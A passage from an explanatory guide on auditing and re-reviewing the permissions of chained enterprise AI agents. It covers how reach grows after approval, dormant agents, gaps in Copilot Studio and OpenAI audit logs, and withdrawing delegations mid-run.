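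AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining automated scans, which can cover every agent daily, with human reviews of whether the business still needs each permission. AWS suggests reviewing high-risk agents more often and warns that automation alone produces findings that nobody acts on.

Reviewers should also fully check a random sample of the chains that software approved. If they check 60 and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the chains software approved are dangerous. If software approved 2,500 chains, more than 100 could still be dangerous, so a company with very sensitive data may want a larger sample.

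## How does an approved chain change, and when should it be reviewed again?

A chain's reach can grow after approval even if nobody edits the approved agent. Different people control the settings that determine the chain's reach, and some of them may not know about the review.

| Change | Who makes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A called agent gains a tool | That agent's builder | Everyone who can start the chain may get the tool's data and actions |
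| A group gains members | An administrator | The new members get whatever the agent can reach |
| A builder is promoted | An administrator, who gives the builder's account more access | Tools on the builder's credentials can open more records |
| A new agent connects | Another builder | That agent's users can send requests into the chain |
| A connection outlives its purpose | Nobody | Reach stays the same, but the reason for approving it has gone |

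The supplier of a connected app can also add new actions to it. OpenAI advises administrators to decide whether new actions become available automatically or wait for a review. The automatic option saves work, but it lets an outside supplier extend what a company's agents can do.

Old connections tend to stay active because removing one might break something. Microsoft warns about MCP tools that builders copy between agents or leave on after the original integration has ended. Some companies set an agent's permissions once and don't change them, so its access can outlast the task, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*.

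### A new tool behind an unchanged agent

Suppose the company built the own-salary lookup from the review and put it in a small "my pay" agent, which the HR help agent calls. When the chain was approved, each employee could use it to read only their own salary.

In spring, team leaders ask for overtime figures. The payroll manager adds a tool to the my pay agent that takes an employee number and returns that person's overtime. She tests it with her own account and publishes the agent with those credentials still in place. All 5,000 employees can now look up anyone's overtime through the HR help agent, which adds 25,000,000 person-record pairs. Nearly all of these pairs give employees access they are not entitled to, although the HR help agent's settings have not changed since the review.

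According to Microsoft, a calling agent in Copilot Studio uses the latest published version of a connected agent, so the new tool would take effect as soon as she published it. But the HR help agent's copy of the description wouldn't change, so its settings would still describe the my pay agent as returning "the employee's own salary". A reviewer who read only those settings would probably approve the chain again.

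The outdated description can also cause a tester to miss the new tool in a quick test, because the HR help agent's model may not send overtime questions to an agent described only as a salary lookup. An employee who asks for the my pay agent by name might still reach it.

Signed tool definitions could make some changes easier to notice. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which a provider signs each version of a tool's definition and declares the permissions the tool needs. Software could hold back a new version until someone had compared it with the approved one. This depends on an accurate definition, since comparing versions won't reveal an effect that the provider left out.

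### Comparing a chain with its approved state

A company can save each chain's map at approval and have software recalculate reach every night. If R₀(p) is what person p could reach at approval and R(p) is what p can reach now, the new access is:

R(p) \ R₀(p)

The symbol \ means "in the first set but not in the second". For the warehouse supervisor, the result would be 5,000 overtime records.

This comparison misses people whose own permissions have shrunk. If a payroll clerk moves to the warehouse but stays on the payroll agent's sharing list, the clerk can still read 5,000 salaries through the agent. R(p) hasn't changed, but 4,999 of those salaries are now excess. The software should also compare R(p) with what p is currently entitled to see and do.

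Version histories help with part of this. OpenAI lets companies see every agent's full configuration and every change made to it, and builders can republish an earlier version. But republishing won't remove new members from a group or permissions from the payroll manager's account.

When another company runs one of the agents in an approved chain, that agent's builder can add a tool without the approving company finding out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends governing agents continuously, but the approving company can't do that alone for an agent it doesn't run. It could require notice of changes by contract, or review the chain on fixed dates.

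### Dormant and ownerless agents

A dormant agent is one that nobody has used for weeks. An agent is ownerless, or "orphaned" in Microsoft's term, when its owner has left the company or an administrator has disabled the owner's account. Both kinds can keep their access. A published agent still responds to calls after people have forgotten it, and an old tool that uses its builder's credentials may still act with that builder's permissions.

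Microsoft's Power Platform Inventory lists agents across a company's environments, with their owners and signs of recent use. Microsoft also provides searches for:

- published agents that have been dormant for 30 days;
- drafts that nobody has changed for 30 days;
- unused tools;
- dormant connections that use the builder's credentials;
- agents whose owners have disabled accounts.

Administrators can quarantine an agent while they decide whether to delete it or give it a new owner. A new owner may reconnect the tools with a different account, so the company should recalculate what the agent can reach after the transfer.

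Thirty days of inactivity is a reasonable starting point, but an agent that prepares annual tax statements would look abandoned for most of the year. An agent can also look idle while other agents are using it, as in Zenity's demonstration. Administrators should therefore check whether anything still calls an agent before they delete it.

An inventory may also cover only one platform. In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, only 5% of organisations used a single agent platform, while 43% used four or more. An April survey found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). To find agents missing from the inventory, the company could use the payroll system's log to list every program and account that reads salaries, then look for each one's owner.

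### What a log has to record

Suppose an employee complains that a colleague knows her salary. According to the payroll system's log, the payroll manager's account opened the record at 10:42. To find out who asked for it, an investigator needs a record of:

- **the requester**, as the sign-in system identified them;
- **each agent and workflow**, with its version and what called it;
- **the credential** that each call used;
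- **the action**, including the record or recipient;
- **the result**, including any refusal.

The records also need a shared identifier. Without one, the investigator would have to match them by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of people use the same agent.

Without such records, the investigator may not be able to tell whether the manager opened the record herself. More than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

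The table compares the data that Copilot Studio sends to Agent 365 with the logs that OpenAI described for its workspace agents in April 2026.

| Needed | Copilot Studio | OpenAI workspace agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Name and ID, when the agent acts on the user's behalf | A trace of every run, though OpenAI's overview doesn't list its fields |
| Each agent | Name and ID, with identifiers that link events | Run events, but no listed event for one agent calling another |
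| Credential | No field for it in Microsoft's sample events | An event called "connector OAuth resolution", which should help identify the connection |
| Action | Tool name and the data sent to it | Events for each request to a connected app |
| Result | Tool's response and agent's answer | Events for completed requests, and the agent's messages |

Microsoft captures Copilot Studio's data only when users sign in, so anonymous use of a public agent leaves no record there. It also excludes agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters, such as "HR help agent for all employees and contractors". It shortens large inputs and outputs and hides sensitive data, which could include the salary the investigator is looking for.

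Microsoft says in its Agent 365 data reference that "who ran this agent" stays blank if the user's ID is missing. The identifier for tracing a request across services also isn't available in Defender's advanced searches.

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, records changes to an agent's settings in a separate log. Microsoft lists entries for sharing, publishing, sign-in settings and changes to an agent's components. Purview keeps records of administrators' changes to agents for up to 180 days, or 365 with a higher-level licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026).

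These entries could alert a reviewer to a change, but only if they appear. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in tests in August and September 2025, the log missed changes to sharing, publishing, sign-in and conversation logging. Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October. In later tests, changes to sign-in and conversation logging again appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the problem. A company can check whether its own log records these changes by making each one to a harmless agent and searching the log a day later.

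OpenAI's records can also disappear before anyone needs them. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide to copying this data into other systems, warns that several of the logs go back only 30 days. OpenAI also has an interface that returns the current state, so an investigator couldn't use it to find out who had access last March. A company that wants to reconstruct older runs has to export logs and settings regularly.

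### What security teams say they can see

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The research came from Illumio and covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

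Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, and it recommends limiting what AI can reach. This commercial interest may have influenced the survey's questions and which results Illumio emphasised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The figures are also self-reported, and respondents may believe that a log is complete when it isn't. Given the gaps that Datadog found, the true share that can audit everything may be below 49%. The two questions also set different standards. A team can see broadly which systems its agents use without being able to trace every action, so the 35-point gap doesn't mean that respondents contradicted themselves.

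Similarly, 26% reported that an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. Companies with poor logs may have missed such connections, so the real figure may be higher.

Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar finding from Palo Alto Networks in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, but both findings come from companies that sell security products.

Only a quarter of respondents in Illumio's survey named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Without a written definition, someone reviewing an approved chain again has nothing to compare its current state with.

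### Withdrawing a permission during a run

A company may need to withdraw a permission while a chain is still running. Suppose a payroll clerk starts a job that emails all 5,000 employees a letter about their new salaries. An agent drafts the letters and hands them to a mailing workflow. Partway through, the payroll manager finds that the figures are wrong and withdraws permission for the job.

| Letters | State | What the company has to do |
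|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Not yet drafted | Stop the agent from reading more salaries |
| 900 | Waiting in the workflow | Cancel them, or have the workflow check permission before each send |
| 100 | Passed to the mail service, which hasn't confirmed delivery | Ask the mail service what happened before retrying |
| 2,000 | Delivered | Send a correction, because withdrawing permission can't recall them |

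If the company cancels only the agent's access, the workflow can still send the 900 waiting letters, because the workflow has its own permission to use the mail service. The company therefore also has to withdraw permission for work that the agent has already handed on.

The 100 unconfirmed letters are harder to deal with. A mail service can recognise a repeated request if both attempts have the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the request or splitting it up, so the second attempt no longer matches the first. They recommend recording the unknown outcome and the permission for the original request.

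A check before each send also can't stop the letters until news of the withdrawal arrives. Suppose the workflow sends ten letters a second and reuses each permission check result for 30 seconds, and the news takes 15 seconds to arrive. The workflow could send another 10 × (30 + 15) = 450 letters, half of those waiting.

### Agents with several sources of authority

Withdrawing a delegation is more complicated when several teams have authorised the same workflow. Suppose payroll and HR have both delegated work to the mailing workflow, which passes some letters to a printing company's agent. If payroll withdraws its delegation, HR should still be able to send letters.

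Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this. They draw delegations as arrows in a graph, G, that starts from trusted sources. Let active(G) be all the agents that a path of valid delegations connects to one of those sources. If the company withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are:

active(G) \ active(G without e)

An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation. The mailing workflow and the printing agent stay active because HR's path remains.

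Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. If the company cancels everything that payroll's delegation led to, HR loses its mailing service. If the company cancels only its own agents, it can miss the printing company's agent when payroll was that agent's only source of authority.

A program also has to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If payroll and HR both withdraw and the program considers each withdrawal separately, it finds a valid path through the other department each time and revokes nothing. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, this mistake left some agents active in about 21% of cases.

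They also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 test withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority from another source. VERA kept the agent active every time, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation revoked it every time. Those results follow from the two rules, so the test is useful mainly for showing that software could collect the necessary evidence from a working framework. The workflows were designed for the test, and VERA relies on other software to deliver withdrawal notices.

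VERA's rule determines whether the mailing workflow keeps its authority, but the 900 incorrect letters must be handled separately. If the workflow checks only whether it may send mail, HR's delegation allows it to send payroll's letters too. Each letter therefore needs a record of the delegation behind it, so that the workflow can cancel payroll's letters and continue with HR's. The rule also doesn't suit actions that need approval from two teams, because it keeps authority in place as long as one source remains.

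### When to review a chain again

Software can handle many changes by recalculating reach, with a person reviewing the chain if anyone's excess access has grown or the map has become incomplete. The following events should trigger that process:

- A builder publishes a new version of any agent or workflow in the chain.
- Any part of the chain gains a tool, an app action or a connection, including a connection from a new caller.
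- The audience grows through sharing, a group or a new channel, or a user's own permissions shrink.
- A tool switches credentials, or the account it uses gains permissions.
- An owner leaves or changes jobs.
- The chain starts reading material from a new source or can send data to a new destination.
- Someone changes the sign-in or logging settings, or expected log entries stop appearing.
- The project that needed the connection ends.
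- A fixed review date arrives, even if nobody has reported a change.
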